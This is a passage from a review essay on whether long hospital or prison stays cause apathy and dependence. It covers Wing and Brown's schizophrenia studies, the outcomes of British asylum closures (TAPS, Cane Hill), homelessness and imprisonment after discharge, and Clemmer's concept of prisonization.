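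Wing and Brown based their predictions on a theory of how disability builds up in schizophrenia. Some impairments, such as poor schooling, predate the illness. Others, which they called primary, belong to the illness itself and include slowness, apathy and disordered thought. Secondary impairments develop afterwards from how the patient and other people react to the illness. Wing and Brown thought surroundings could also affect primary impairments. Too little stimulation would increase withdrawal, and too much would bring out delusions and hallucinations. So Wing (1970), in *Differences between the hospitals in 1960*, predicted that what he and Brown called clinical poverty (blunted emotion, little speech and social withdrawal) would go together with social poverty (an environment with little contact, occupation or stimulation). He expected florid symptoms, if anything, to be more common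 where life was most stimulating. The three groups of patients were similar in age and length of stay, though Mapperley Hospital had rather more patients in their fifties and more who had stayed over 21 years, which Wing allowed for in the analysis.

The hospitals did differ, according to figures summarized by Csipke, Flach and colleagues (2013) in *Inpatient care 50 years after the process of deinstitutionalisation*. In two of them, patients spent four or five hours a day off the ward, mostly at work, and about two more hours on leisure. In the third, they spent about one hour a day off the ward and some three hours on work and leisure together. The time a patient spent doing nothing correlated with flat emotion (r = 0.49), poverty of speech (0.47) and above all social withdrawal (0.63), but hardly at all with incoherent speech (0.13) or delusions (−0.08). A correlation of 0.63 means that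 differences in idle time could statistically account for about 40 per cent of the differences in withdrawal.

The idle patients were no more deluded or incoherent than the others, which suggests that they were not simply the sickest. But the figures are also what one would expect if clinical poverty caused the idleness. A patient who hardly speaks and avoids company will spend much of the day doing nothing wherever he lives, and nurses will probably not pick him for the workshop. A difference between hospitals does not settle the matter either, because a hospital that had already discharged its livelier patients would be left with a more withdrawn population.

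Changes over time gave stronger evidence. Between 1960 and 1964, social conditions improved in all three hospitals and clinical poverty decreased. Patients got better on wards where the environment became richer, and the best predictor of improvement was a reduction in the time spent doing nothing. This compares each patient with the same patient four years earlier, so differences in illness, childhood or schooling can't explain the change. Selective discharge can't explain it either, as long as the same people are compared. Most of these patients had been ill for many years, and there was no reason to expect their withdrawal to lift on its own just when the wards improved.

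The evidence is still not experimental, because Wing and Brown did not randomly choose which patients would have more to do. Patients who became less withdrawn for another reason, such as a change of drugs, would also have got up and found an occupation. Staff involved in the reforms may also have become more hopeful about their patients and rated them more kindly. But the quality of the measurements is supported by one reassuring check. Wing correlated fifteen of the main variables with one another in 1960 and again in 1964, and the results were closely similar even though different nurses had made the ratings.

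Wing (1970), in *Institutionalism and schizophrenia*, concluded that the environment had produced "a substantial proportion, though by no means all" of the long-stay patients' disability. He added that reform might run its course, so hospitals could not count on continued improvement. Later researchers summarized the same results more cautiously, as a weak causal relationship in a proportion of the patients. The two descriptions differ partly in emphasis, since both leave much of the apathy unexplained.

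Reluctance to leave grew with length of stay, as it had in Wing's London samples. Wing also predicted that the proportion of patients who wanted to leave would differ little between the hospitals, however stimulating or dull they were. In his theory, better occupation would make patients livelier but no keener to leave.

Wing's London results do not rule out institutional causes of apathy, though they have sometimes served as an argument against them because symptoms did not get worse with length of stay. Wing left out everyone resident for less than two years and acknowledged that he could not exclude rapid deterioration before then. If a ward makes people apathetic within the first year and their condition then levels off, a comparison of patients at five, ten and twenty years will show no trend, even though the ward caused the apathy.

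### A fourth hospital in 1990

Curson, Pantelis and colleagues (1992), in *Institutionalism and Schizophrenia 30 Years on*, used Wing and Brown's instruments to assess the long-stay patients with schizophrenia in a fourth British hospital. Social and clinical poverty were still associated, but much more weakly than in 1960. Patients who had stayed longer were no more reluctant to leave than the others.

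The most surprising result was that patients spent more time doing nothing than those in the dullest of the original three hospitals, even though this hospital had far more nurses per patient than the hospitals of 1960. Four-fifths did nothing for more than five hours a day. Yet the patients' illness was no more severe than that of the patients thirty years before.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that idleness causes apathy, because patients who had less to do should have been worse. One possible explanation is that nearly everyone sat idle for most of the day, so differences in idleness were too small to predict much. The sample may also have changed, because by 1990 hospitals had been discharging patients for decades and those who remained were presumably the ones nobody could place elsewhere. Such a group would probably be more severely ill than the patients of 1960, so finding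 them equally ill might mean that something else, perhaps better treatment, had offset the effects of both selection and idleness. Curson's study compared different people in different hospitals thirty years apart, so it is weaker evidence about causes than the changes Wing and Brown observed in the same patients, but it does show that the association found in 1960 does not hold in all long-stay wards.

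In *Comment on Institutionalism and Schizophrenia 30 Years On*, Wing (1992) congratulated Curson's team and wrote that he and Brown were intrigued enough to want to reanalyse their own data, which would mean rebuilding the original database.

Having more nurses had not led to more activity in 1990, and Csipke and colleagues found the same on eight acute wards in London two decades later. The 116 patients they interviewed spent about three and a half hours a week in organized group activities, less than in even the least active of Wing and Brown's hospitals, and over a quarter took part in none. Nurses blamed the low activity on crises, paperwork and staff shortages. The amount of activity did not vary with the severity of symptoms, but patients who took part in none had more negative symptoms, roughly what Wing and Brown called clinical poverty, than the rest (an average of 14.3 against 11.6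 on a standard scale). Patients held under the Mental Health Act took part in as much as voluntary patients did, which suggests that legal compulsion did not cause the inactivity. However, half of the patients had been in hospital for less than seven weeks, so the study concerns boredom on modern wards more than institutionalization.

### The case that the illness causes the apathy

Most of the patients in these studies had schizophrenia, so psychiatrists who doubted Barton could argue that he had only renamed a symptom of the illness. A simple comparison of patients inside and outside hospital can't settle this. *Predictors of Psychosocial Functioning Among Long-stay Schizophrenia Patients*, a recent Malaysian study, reports an average social functioning score of 69.68 among long-stay patients and 84.37 among patients living in the community. Life in hospital could cause this gap, but so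 could the illness, since hospitals keep the people who function worst.

Johnstone, Owens and colleagues (1981), in *Institutionalization and the Defects of Schizophrenia*, traced 120 patients with schizophrenia who had left hospital five to nine years earlier. They assessed the patients' mental state, behaviour, cognition and neurological condition, and compared them with 510 in-patients they had studied before. After allowing for age and length of illness, they found no difference between the groups in positive symptoms, negative symptoms or behaviour, which counts against the hospital as the cause of apathy. The in-patients did worse on cognitive tests, so the study does not rule out the hospital as a cause of cognitive deficits. Chow and Priebe's review mistakenly reports that the study found no difference in cognition.

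The way patients were selected for discharge strengthens this argument. Doctors had discharged these patients because they were well enough to live outside, so at the time they were presumably less disabled than those who stayed. If hospital life causes apathy, several more years of it should have widened the gap. Instead, the discharged patients were now as apathetic as those still in hospital. Johnstone and colleagues concluded that the deficits are part of the disease and that any effect of institutionalization is relatively small.

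In a letter to the same journal, *Institutionalization and the defects of schizophrenia*, Katona (1982) objected that nurses had rated the in-patients' behaviour while relatives had rated the out-patients', so the ratings might not be comparable. He also argued that the cognitive difference would be expected if the in-patients were those too disabled to be discharged. Johnstone and colleagues replied that their interviewers had completed every rating themselves, using information from whoever regularly cared for the patient. They could not tell whether the in-patients' cognition had been worse before they fell ill, had declined early and so kept them from being discharged, or had declined because of institutional care.

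Their answer on the ratings is reasonable, but a larger problem is that discharge does not necessarily restore a normal life. A discharged patient may live in one room without a job and see almost nobody, like the pensioners whom Jha thought prone to the same symptoms. If the out-patients lived this way, they may have declined because of social poverty outside the hospital. The hospital would then be less to blame, but the disease would not be the only cause. These patients also had someone who regularly cared for them. Some may have had relatives who decided nearly everything for them, in which case the study compared two groups that both had little self-direction.

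Mathai and Gopinath, in *Deficits of Chronic Schizophrenia in Relation to Long-Term Hospitalisation*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing out-patients, day patients and long-stay in-patients in India. They also studied sixteen manic-depressive patients, whose illness is less closely linked with lasting apathy. Such patients could in principle show what a long stay does to people without schizophrenia, but sixteen are too few to tell us much. Abrahamson (1993), in *Institutionalisation and the Long-Term Course of Schizophrenia*, found it ironic that these doubts had arisen just as hospital closures were exposing the practices that "institutionalisation" described. He argued that the long-term course of schizophrenia supports the concept, and warned that the gap between theory and practice might be risky for the future care of patients outside hospital.

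The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a disease can cause a symptom while the surroundings determine how bad it gets. Wing and Brown thought that apathy was a primary impairment in many patients and that dull wards made it worse. A comparison like Johnstone's would miss the effect of dull wards if life outside was just as dull. Wing and Brown's results are also consistent with a large part of the apathy remaining after any ward reform.

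Psychiatrists still disagree about how much each cause contributes. According to the European Psychiatric Association's *EPA guidance on assessment of negative symptoms in schizophrenia*, there is little evidence on how social deprivation affects these symptoms. Patients seem to improve after leaving institutions, but it is unclear whether this is because they left or because they joined community programmes. A later study, *Environmental deprivation is associated with reward processing impairments and negative symptoms*, links such symptoms to a lack of resources and opportunities in a person's surroundings, which extends Wing and Brown's idea beyond the ward. As with their 1960 figures, the direction of cause is uncertain, because people with severe negative symptoms tend to end up in poor surroundings.

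### Patients who preferred to stay

The illness is a much weaker explanation of reluctance to leave. Goldman's 1965 study of 358 institutionalized male veterans found that a sizeable number had no substantial interest in ever returning to the community. Johnson and Rhodes also cite Weinstein's review of attitude studies, but it measured patients' opinions of the hospital, and a patient can think well of a hospital and still want to go home. In Tan's sample of 100 patients, 45 were content to stay and 39 said they were afraid of leaving the security of the hospital, a fear Tan called irrational.

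Long-stay patients' reluctance to leave may have been quite rational. Brown, Carstairs and Topping (1958), in *Post-Hospital Adjustment of Chronic Mental Patients*, reported that until the 1950s a patient who had spent two years continuously in hospital had a low chance of discharge, and that by the eleventh year the chance had fallen to about one in a hundred. A patient who kept wanting to leave faced disappointment year after year. Giving up the wish made life easier, and it need not mean that he had lost the capacity to want things. This explanation would also fit Curson's result that the link between length of stay and reluctance to leave had disappeared by 1990, when a long stay no longer meant staying for good. But the kind of patient who remained had also changed, which could have had the same effect, so the fit is only suggestive.

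Patients who did get out often came back. Rosenblatt and Mayer studied readmissions to Bronx State Hospital in 1974 and found that people with more previous admissions were more likely to return, however severe their illness. They found the same pattern in two dozen other studies covering 36 groups of patients. Habit may explain this, or it may be that a patient loses more of his job, friends and lodgings with each stay and so has less to go back to. Rosenheck and Neale (1998) give some support to the second explanation. Using five years of data from nine American veterans' hospitals, they linked intensive treatment in the community with less use of the hospital. If people need the hospital less when they have more help outside, part of their attachment to it is a judgement about the alternatives. A patient who compares the options and prefers the ward has made a decision, though from a poor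 set of options, so his preference is weak evidence that he has lost the ability to decide.

### Lack of choice or lack of stimulation

None of these studies separates lack of choice from lack of stimulation, because none compared patients who had chosen their occupation with patients whom the staff had assigned to it. Wing and Brown's hospitals differed mainly in how much there was to do. The better hospitals may also have allowed patients more freedom, but no one measured that separately. Some of the conditions that make up social poverty involve both choice and stimulation. For example, patients who go out of the hospital have company and things to look at, and they also decide where to walk.

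Idle time was the best predictor of improvement, which favours stimulation as the explanation. Patients who went from sitting in a chair to working in a hospital workshop became livelier, and there is no sign that they had much say in what they did there. However, idle time may have been the best predictor partly because it is easier to measure. Staff can report fairly accurately how many hours a patient sits doing nothing, but there is no equally good measure of how far he decides things for himself. A well-measured cause tends to look more important in a statistical comparison than a badly measured one, even if the two matter equally.

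The effect of losing self-direction is even harder to test. In 1960, hardly any long-stay patients in the three hospitals had control over where they lived or what their lives were for. A loss shared by nearly all of them can't explain why some were more apathetic than others, even if it harmed them all. Only a comparison with people outside could reveal its effect. In Johnstone's study, the nearest to such a comparison, discharged patients were just as apathetic as those in hospital. This is some evidence that losing self-direction in hospital adds little to the apathy of schizophrenia, but its strength depends on whether the discharged patients were really running their own lives.

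Reluctance to leave is a better place to look for such an effect, because in Wing's studies it grew with length of stay. Gradually losing the habit of planning one's life would produce that pattern, but so would losing family, friends and a trade, which also becomes more likely with each year of the stay.

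## What happened to patients when the hospitals closed

Doctors had chosen which of Johnstone's patients would leave hospital, so those who left may have differed from those who stayed. Hospital closures offered a better comparison because almost everyone had to leave. In 1961 Enoch Powell, then Britain's Minister of Health, told hospital authorities that in fifteen years they might need no more than half their places for mental illness, which would make at least 75,000 beds redundant. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, which quotes the speech, traces the policy to new drugs, changing attitudes, abuse scandals and the wish to spend less. None of these reasons depended on whether a particular patient had recovered.

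Hospital closures were natural experiments because they changed patients' living conditions for reasons largely unconnected with the patients themselves. People who had lived in institutions for decades moved to houses with far fewer rules, and researchers could assess them before and after the move. Patients should have become livelier if the rules had made them passive and the effect could wear off, but should have changed little if schizophrenia was the cause.

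Hospital closures don't isolate the effect of self-direction, because a patient who moves to a house gets a better room, new staff and new neighbours as well as a say in small matters. A failure to improve is therefore easier to interpret than an improvement, provided that the new home let the patient decide more.

### Friern and Claybury

The most thorough study followed the closure of Friern and Claybury, two hospitals in north London. Leff's group, the Team for the Assessment of Psychiatric Services (TAPS), began work in May 1985, and *The TAPS Project* (Leff, Trieman and colleagues, 2000) summarizes its thirteen years of research. The team studied long-stay patients, defined as people without dementia who had been in hospital for more than a year. It assessed them on the wards, then one year and five years after they left. In all, 670 moved out, a third of whom had become long-stay only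 after the study began. *Long-stay patients discharged from psychiatric hospitals* (Leff and Trieman, 2000) reports that 126 died before the five-year follow-up and that the team obtained data on 523 of the survivors, nearly all of them.

Nearly 80 per cent of the patients went to staffed houses with an average of eight residents. The hospital wards had 26 rules and restrictions on average, and the new homes had 10. Patients appreciated the freedom, and at five years 84 per cent wanted to stay where they were. *Team for the Assessment of Psychiatric Services (TAPS) Project 33* (Leff, Trieman and Gooch, 1996) reported more than 80 per cent at one year too, so the preference seems to have lasted. If patients simply liked wherever they were used to living, most would have wanted to stay at Friern, where they had lived much longer.

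Patients' symptoms and problems of social behaviour did not change overall, but their practical abilities improved. They learned to use public transport and other local facilities, which fits Goffman's guess that inmates lose such skills only for a time. They also got better at domestic tasks in the first year but lost some of these gains over the next four. They made more friends and had more people to confide in, but they saw less of their relatives, and most still had impoverished social lives.

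Over the five years, 38 per cent went back into hospital at some point, and a third of those stayed for more than a year. Dayson, who studied the first 278 people to leave, found that the usual reason for readmission in the first year was a worsening of the illness, and that most returned to their community home when they recovered. The readmissions therefore don't mean that patients missed the institution. Four patients became homeless, three of whom had been vagrants before they entered hospital. Neither the death rate nor the suicide rate rose.

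Some of the patients' isolation came from the neighbours. When another London hospital, Tooting Bec, was closing, the team studied two staffed homes in adjacent districts and ran an education campaign about mental illness in only one of the streets. Some neighbours there visited the patients and invited them home, and the patients' social networks grew. In the other street nobody did this, and the networks stayed the same size. Because there was only one home in each condition, some other difference between the houses could explain the result. Still, a researcher who rated the isolated patients as withdrawn would have been partly measuring how often neighbours invited them over.

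### Why the first people to leave improved

An earlier TAPS follow-up had more hopeful results. Leff, Thornicroft and colleagues (1994), in *The TAPS Project. 22*, assessed 114 patients in hospital and again one year and five years after discharge. Between the one-year and five-year interviews, the patients' negative symptoms, speech and non-verbal behaviour improved, and they valued their freedom more over time. This seemed to show that apathy could lessen after patients left the ward, but Leff and his co-authors warned that the conclusions might not hold for all long-stay patients.

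Trieman and Leff (2002), in *Long-term outcome of long-stay psychiatric in-patients*, state that negative symptoms improved significantly in the earlier groups to leave but did not change across the 670 patients as a whole. The later leavers therefore can't have improved on average and may have got slightly worse. The most likely reason is that the hospitals discharged the most able patients first. Care cost £347 a week for the first year's leavers and £819 for the eighth year's, at 1997–98 prices, which shows how much less able the later leavers were.

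The most able patients may have had milder illnesses, so that more of their apathy came from the ward and could wear off, or people well enough to leave first might have improved anyway. The team could not tell which, because it had no comparison group that stayed in hospital for the same five years. Its matched study, *Quality of life of long-stay patients discharged from two psychiatric institutions*, compared 494 leavers with similar patients who were likely to remain, but only for one year. The 114 patients improved after that first year.

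Staff thought 72 patients were too disturbed, or too disturbing to the public, for an ordinary home. Just before Friern Hospital closed in 1993, these patients moved to four special units with up to 1.7 staff for each patient. They were 45 years old on average and had been in hospital for about three years, so few of them had spent decades in an asylum. Little changed in the first year. By the fifth, staff reported half as many problem behaviours, and the proportion of patients who were physically aggressive had fallen from 47 to 7 per cent. The patients also looked after themselves better and did more domestic work, and 29 of them had moved on to community homes, care homes or, in two cases, a flat or their family. Yet their negative symptoms, which include apathy and withdrawal, got worse. Gains in practical skills are therefore poor evidence that patients have become less apathetic.

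These four units also allow a small comparison of strict and permissive regimes. The TAPS team scored each place by its rules and restrictions. A converted Victorian house scored 27, about as restrictive as the old wards, while a hostel of three homely houses with no locked doors scored 10, the same as sheltered housing in the community. Both had 1.7 staff per patient, and patients were assigned to units by where they came from, not how ill they were. If restriction was holding patients back, more of them should have moved on to ordinary homes from the hostel. Trieman and Leff found no significant difference between the units in the proportion who moved on. But only 61 patients, spread over four units, were still alive at five years, so the study could have detected only a large difference, and moving on is not the same as regaining initiative. The result is therefore only weak evidence against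 a strong effect of everyday rules.

### Thirty years at Cane Hill

Thornicroft, a psychiatrist who had worked with TAPS, set out to test whether discharge reverses what he called institutionalism. He wanted to randomize patients, but the local health authorities refused. Instead, *Outcomes for Long-Term Patients One Year After Discharge From a Psychiatric Hospital* (Thornicroft, Bebbington and Leff, 2005) compared patients discharged when Cane Hill, a hospital south of London, closed with 131 patients who were staying on at Friern and Claybury. The two groups were matched for age, sex and severity of disturbed behaviour. The Cane Hill group began with 73 people from the Camberwell district, but 13 died of natural causes before the follow-up, leaving 60. They were mostly elderly, more than nine in ten had schizophrenia, and they had spent about 30 years in hospital.

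A year after the move, the researchers found no difference in symptoms between the patients who had left and those who had stayed, and almost none in social behaviour, although those who had left were less likely to act on bizarre ideas. They found no evidence that the features of institutionalism had lessened. Friendships had increased slightly in both groups. The patients who stayed were also receiving some rehabilitation, in hospitals preparing to close, so the comparison may understate the effects of discharge.

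The patients' opinions changed far more than their symptoms. At least 85 per cent preferred the new home to the hospital, and nearly two-thirds wanted to stay there for good. Forty per cent had noticed good changes in themselves, and 4 per cent had noticed bad ones. These answers come from only 40 patients, and the frailest and most withdrawn probably did not answer. Some people liked the house better than the ward but still hoped to go somewhere else, which does not fit well with the resignation that Barton described.

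Even before the move, only a third of the Cane Hill leavers had wanted to remain in hospital. Given what Wing found about length of stay, we would expect nearly everyone to want to stay after 30 years. The planned closure may explain the difference, because it made the wish to leave realistic. Patients who had seemed attached to the hospital may have been making the best of it.

### Why the apathy persisted

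In both London studies, patients liked their new homes and remained about as ill, and others found much the same. Donnelly, McGilloway and colleagues (1996), in *Leaving hospital*, followed 188 people who left six hospitals in Northern Ireland and saw little change. There are several possible explanations for why people changed so little after three decades on a ward and one or five years of relative freedom.

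One explanation is that the hospital had done permanent damage, as Goffman feared for the withdrawn patient. *Transition of Mental Health Services from Institutional to Community-Based Care Abroad*, a 2025 review written for Slovenia, associates longer stays with worse outcomes, which fits this explanation. But sicker people stay longer, so their illness could also explain the association. The London groups also don't show the expected pattern. The 72 difficult patients, who had stayed three years on average, became more withdrawn, while the Cane Hill patients, who had stayed thirty, did not change. The groups also differed in illness, so this is only a rough check. The improvement of the first patients to leave Friern is a stronger objection, because permanent damage would not lift after a few years.

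A plainer explanation is that the apathy had been part of the illness all along. This fits the unchanged symptoms better than any other explanation and agrees with what Johnstone found. Preparation for discharge could still help, however. *Clinical and Social Outcomes five years after closing a mental hospital* (Mastroeni, Bellotti and colleagues, 2005) reports a trial in Como, northern Italy, that assigned all 149 residents of a closing hospital to either six months of intensive, goal-oriented rehabilitation before discharge or routine care. Assessors who didn't know which group each patient was in rated them every year for five years. The prepared patients were less impaired and less disabled throughout. Both groups made the same move, so neither the move nor a disability already fixed by illness can explain the difference. It is unclear from the trial whether the patients gained from working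 towards goals or from six months of extra attention.

A year may have been too short for improvement to show. The problem behaviour of the 72 difficult patients hardly changed in the first year but had halved by the fifth, and the first Friern leavers also improved late. Someone who has let others plan his days for thirty years might need several years to start planning them himself again, and Thornicroft's study could not have detected such a slow change. But on average, the symptoms of the full Friern and Claybury group had not improved after five years.

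The remaining possibility is that patients still had too little say in their new homes. Only one Cane Hill patient moved to independent accommodation. The others went to 24-hour staffed houses, residential homes, nursing homes and board-and-care homes. Thornicroft and colleagues credited the patients' changed views to greater choice in everyday activities, but their own ratings hardly support this. The new homes were less restrictive only in their rooms and residential services, while rules about activities, possessions, meals and hygiene did not change significantly. Patients may therefore have gained hardly any choice in everyday matters such as what to eat and how to spend the afternoon.

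The TAPS team surveyed 502 staff in the Friern group homes and found that just over half had no formal qualification. After a nine-session course, staff put forward their own view less often and did more to confirm the patient's view of himself, which suggests that they had done little of this before. Leff said that the staff of an institution are often more institutionalized than the patients. *The Effectiveness of Mental Health Rehabilitation Services* (Dalton-Locke, Marston and colleagues, 2021) describes a Danish study in which people who moved into supported housing spent an average of 27 days in hospital in the following year, against 167 in the year before. The Danish researchers nonetheless called the housing "new asylums in the community", with vague treatment and daily costs like those of a long-stay hospital, though they had not formally assessed the quality of care.

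Few rehabilitation patients go on to live independently. In an English study that Dalton-Locke and colleagues cite, only 10 per cent of 124 rehabilitation patients were living fully independently within five years. *A 10-year follow-up service evaluation of the treatment pathway outcomes for patients* (Edwards, Meaden and Commander, 2023) traced 85 patients from nine English rehabilitation wards. Over ten years, 59 left, 29 of whom came back, and 19 never left. Nine were living independently at the end of the ten years or when they died.

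People with learning disabilities provide a partial check, because most of them do not have schizophrenia, so its apathy can't explain how they fare. *A Systematic Review of Outcomes for People With Intellectual Disabilities* (Rubenstein, Glasby and colleagues, 2026) covers 27 British studies of people with learning disabilities, autism or both who had left long-stay hospitals. Their lives generally improved, but often only for the first few years, and rarely to the level of comparable people outside. One study followed 20 men for six years. Their material conditions were better, but they went on living institutionalized lives, and the quality of their support depended on the manager of the home. Another study followed 282 people for up to twelve years. Many were very happy with their accommodation compared with hospital, but a significant minority complained about privacy, choice and continuing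 restrictions. Their disabilities also limited what people in these studies could do, but an early gain that then levels off is what one would expect if the move improved the surroundings and left the same kind of person in charge.

Rubenstein and colleagues also found that studies relying on staff or other proxies tended to report larger gains in quality of life than studies that asked the residents. This is a reason for caution about any resettlement result based on carers' ratings, including results from some of the TAPS scales. The preference for the new homes is more reliable evidence because it came from the patients.

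Of these explanations, illness best accounts for the apathy that remained, but the closures could not test the explanation that homes still decided too much for patients. Moving out reduced the number of rules and gave patients some routine choice, but it gave few of them self-direction. A health authority decided that they would move, and most moved into places where staff were on hand to run things. These studies therefore could not show whether losing control of one's life has an effect that only regaining it can undo. Housing First, which immediately gives homeless people with severe mental illness a permanent tenancy and a visiting support team, comes much closer to giving people that control. Dalton-Locke and colleagues considered the evidence for services of this kind the strongest they had reviewed. But they looked at hospital use and moves to other housing, not apathy, and most people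 in these schemes had not spent decades on a ward.

The lack of randomization affects all these comparisons. *Mental health supported accommodation services*, another systematic review, examined 35 papers on people resettled from long-stay hospitals and found only one randomized trial among the studies good enough to use. Matching patients for age, sex and behaviour does not account for other reasons staff discharged one person and kept another, such as a willing relative or a hopeful nurse. Using controls from another hospital, as at Cane Hill, avoids some of this bias, but those patients may receive different care. The findings least likely to result from these problems are those that hold in several places with different methods, including the stable symptoms and the preference for the new homes.

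### Homelessness and prison

Winkler, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Deinstitutionalised patients, homelessness and imprisonment*, searched for every study that had followed or traced individual long-stay patients after discharge. They found 23, from 13 countries, covering patients discharged between 1970 and 2011 after average stays of 8 to 37 years. Fifteen reported no homelessness, and where researchers confirmed any, the rate never exceeded 2 per cent. Of the 18 studies that recorded whether patients were imprisoned, 11 found that none were. Critics of the closures had feared that these patients would end up on the streets or in prison.

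The highest rate of imprisonment in the review, 3 of 73 patients from Cane Hill, is probably an error. In a passage about the patients' histories, Thornicroft and colleagues wrote only that three had ever been convicted of an offence. Without that figure, the highest rate is 1.6 per cent, or one of 64 patients in Rhode Island.

Nearly all of these patients managed with support, which counts against the common view that people who have lived for decades under others' direction will do badly if released. It is harder to say how much the support mattered. The TAPS researchers stressed that the London programme was well planned and well funded, costing about as much as hospital care. Winkler and colleagues recount that the American plan of the 1960s promised 2,000 community mental health centres and 7 billion dollars, but that President Nixon then severely restricted the money. Schutt (2016),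 in *Social Environment and Mental Illness*, concluded from a broad review that discharge without supportive programmes was associated with more homelessness and imprisonment among the most chronically ill. He thought the old dispute between hospital and community was misplaced, because people did better in supportive surroundings in either.

Follow-ups of individual patients can't confirm that unsupported discharge harmed people in the United States. The earliest American patients in Winkler's review left hospital in 1980, well after the first great wave of discharges, and the three American studies it includes report few bad outcomes. The evidence for harm therefore comes mostly from national statistics and from studies of the psychiatric histories of homeless people and prisoners. Those studies can't show how many former patients did well.

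In 1939, the psychiatrist Lionel Penrose observed that European countries with fewer mental hospital places tended to have more prisoners. *The Penrose hypothesis in the second half of the 20th century* (Wild, Alder and Weich, 2022) tested this relationship on English figures from 1960 to 2019, a period in which the number of psychiatric beds fell from 201,275 to 19,389. Newcastle University (2021) reported the study's finding that for every 100 beds closed, there were 36 more prisoners ten years later, 33 of them men.

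If the extra prisoners had been discharged patients, about a third of those discharged would have gone to prison, but the follow-ups found that between 0 and 2 per cent did. Winkler and colleagues concluded that such national comparisons were probably confounded by other changes that filled the prisons over the same years, such as harsher drug laws, unemployment and more expensive housing. An accompanying editorial by Taylor Salisbury and Thornicroft (2016) was titled *Deinstitutionalisation does not increase imprisonment or homelessness*.

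Mundt (2016), in the letter *Deinstitutionalisation, imprisonment and homelessness*, replied that the review had studied the wrong people. Elderly patients can be expected to commit few crimes after decades in hospital. The people at risk are young, severely ill and often use drugs, and an earlier generation of doctors might have admitted them for years. Mundt had found a strong relationship between falling bed numbers and rising prison numbers in South America, though he acknowledged that the European findings were less robust. Both kinds of evidence could be right, since closing a bed may not harm the patient who leaves it but may still affect someone who never gets a bed. Against this, Winkler and colleagues cite a Danish trial that randomized newly admitted patients with schizophrenia-type illness and, over five years, found no grounds for preferring hospital-based treatment.

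London had a similar contrast between old and new patients. Timms and Craig (2016) agreed that the asylum closures had caused little homelessness there, and suspected the closure of most of the city's hostel beds in the 1980s instead. But in their South London service for homeless people, 60 per cent of recent referrals had already been in contact with local mental health services, and these people had spent an average of 65 days as in-patients. Hospitals short of beds had been discharging them quickly, sometimes to the street.

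None of these people had become homeless because long residence had taught them to depend on an institution, and most had never been in one for long. So homelessness after discharge, though serious, is weak evidence about the effects of lost choice. Neither its rarity among the old patients nor its frequency among the new ones should be used to measure institutionalization.

### From one institution to another

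A hospital can also close without its patients leaving institutional life. Of the Cane Hill patients, 22 per cent went to nursing homes, and Winkler and colleagues doubted whether such places belong to the community. One hospital in their review, Sasagawa in Japan, became accommodation for its own former patients. Mental hospitals also remained the prominent form of care in most European Union countries, according to a 2024 survey cited in the Slovenian review.

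For people with learning disabilities and autistic people in England, smaller specialist hospitals partly replaced the asylums. Rubenstein and colleagues report that about 2,050 were in-patients at the end of December 2024, that 52 per cent had been in hospital for more than two years, and that 16 per cent had been there for more than ten. Many stay because nobody has found them suitable housing or support. Rubenstein and colleagues call this re-institutionalization. The term fits the legal position, since these patients are typically detained under the Mental Health Act, whereas the asylum patients who stayed longest in the 1990s were mostly voluntary. Those detained often do not know when they will leave.

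In the United States, half of the states reported a shortage of psychiatric beds in 2002, and 43 of 48 did in 2025, according to NRI. The most common shortage, in 37 states, was of beds for forensic patients, whom the courts have sent. Beds reserved for these patients are not available to people who seek help voluntarily, so hospitals may be becoming harder to enter by choice and harder to leave.

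Homeless shelters in New York City have taken over part of the asylum's role. The number of specialized mental health shelters rose from 21 to 42 between 2014 and 2025, according to *Systems Under Strain* (2025), a report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. They now house more seriously mentally ill people than the jails and psychiatric hospitals do. The state has begun adding hospital beds again, and the report concludes that deinstitutionalization there is over.

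*Homelessness and Severe Mental Illness* (2025) describes a 59-year-old woman with schizophrenia who had been in hospital more than 18 times. After each stay, staff found her somewhere to live, including group homes, single rooms, and both supported and independent apartments. Each arrangement broke down because she abused the other residents and could not keep herself or her room clean. Two days after leaving a long-stay state hospital, she was in an emergency department, filthy and dishevelled, and her doctors decided to send her back. She had been offered more freedom than almost any of the Cane Hill patients, but her ability to use it depended on her illness and on how much help she received with her housing.

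## Surveys of prisonization

Mental illness complicates research on prisons less than research on asylums, because most prisoners are not psychotic. Yet staff make nearly all everyday decisions for them, sometimes for many years. But many prisoners had learned the habits of a criminal life before they arrived. Since the 1940s sociologists have tried, mostly with questionnaires, to separate the effects of prison from what prisoners were already like.

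### Clemmer's prison community

Donald Clemmer, a sociologist for the state of Illinois in the 1930s, introduced the term "prisonization" in *The Prison Community* (1940) for a prisoner's gradual adoption of the prison's customs and general culture. In *Observations on Imprisonment as a Source of Criminality* (1950), he compared it with assimilation, in which immigrants take on the ways of a new country.

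Clemmer thought every prisoner became prisonized to some degree. A new prisoner has a number instead of a name and soon learns that the warden is all-powerful. Within months he calls the officers "screws", wears his cap as the others do and eats quickly. At first he hardly notices that the prison supplies his food, clothing and shelter. Later he comes to think that "the environment should administer to him" and that he owes nothing in return. He also wants a good job, usually a comfortable and rather isolated one where he can serve his time without trouble. Clemmer believed that many years of these universal influences could by themselves make it almost impossible for a man to live happily in any community. People who served only a year or so took up their lives again without much difficulty.

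This is very close to institutionalization as psychiatrists described it. Martin made the same point about hospital provision fifteen years later, and Clemmer's prisoner in his quiet job resembles Goffman's colonized inmate.

Clemmer was more worried by a deeper change, in which a prisoner accepts the other prisoners' values and rules, such as never helping the staff. He listed seven conditions that favour it:

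- a sentence of many years
- an unstable personality, combined with a capacity for strong convictions and loyalty
- few good relationships outside
- readiness to join a close group of prisoners
- almost blind acceptance of the group's code
- being placed by chance with cellmates and workmates of the same outlook
- willingness to gamble and to take part in what he called abnormal sexual behaviour

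Several of these seven factors are signs of prisonization more than causes of it. A man who accepts the code blindly is already prisonized, so the list can't explain how he came to accept it. None of the factors concerns the loss of choice, although a long sentence prolongs that loss along with every other condition of prison life.

Clemmer called his evidence observations and "rather crude deductions". He did not think prisoners were united. According to *Prisonisering*, Olaussen's Norwegian review of this research, Clemmer found that 40 per cent of the prisoners belonged to no group with strong ties, 42 per cent had only superficial contacts, and about 18 per cent belonged to a close group of two to seven men. Clemmer described prisonization as irregular, since some men became almost completely prisonized and then dropped out of group life for months or years. He thought that researchers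 had to study it case by case and ruled out quantitative methods, but the sociologists who tested his idea used them.

### Sykes's pains of imprisonment

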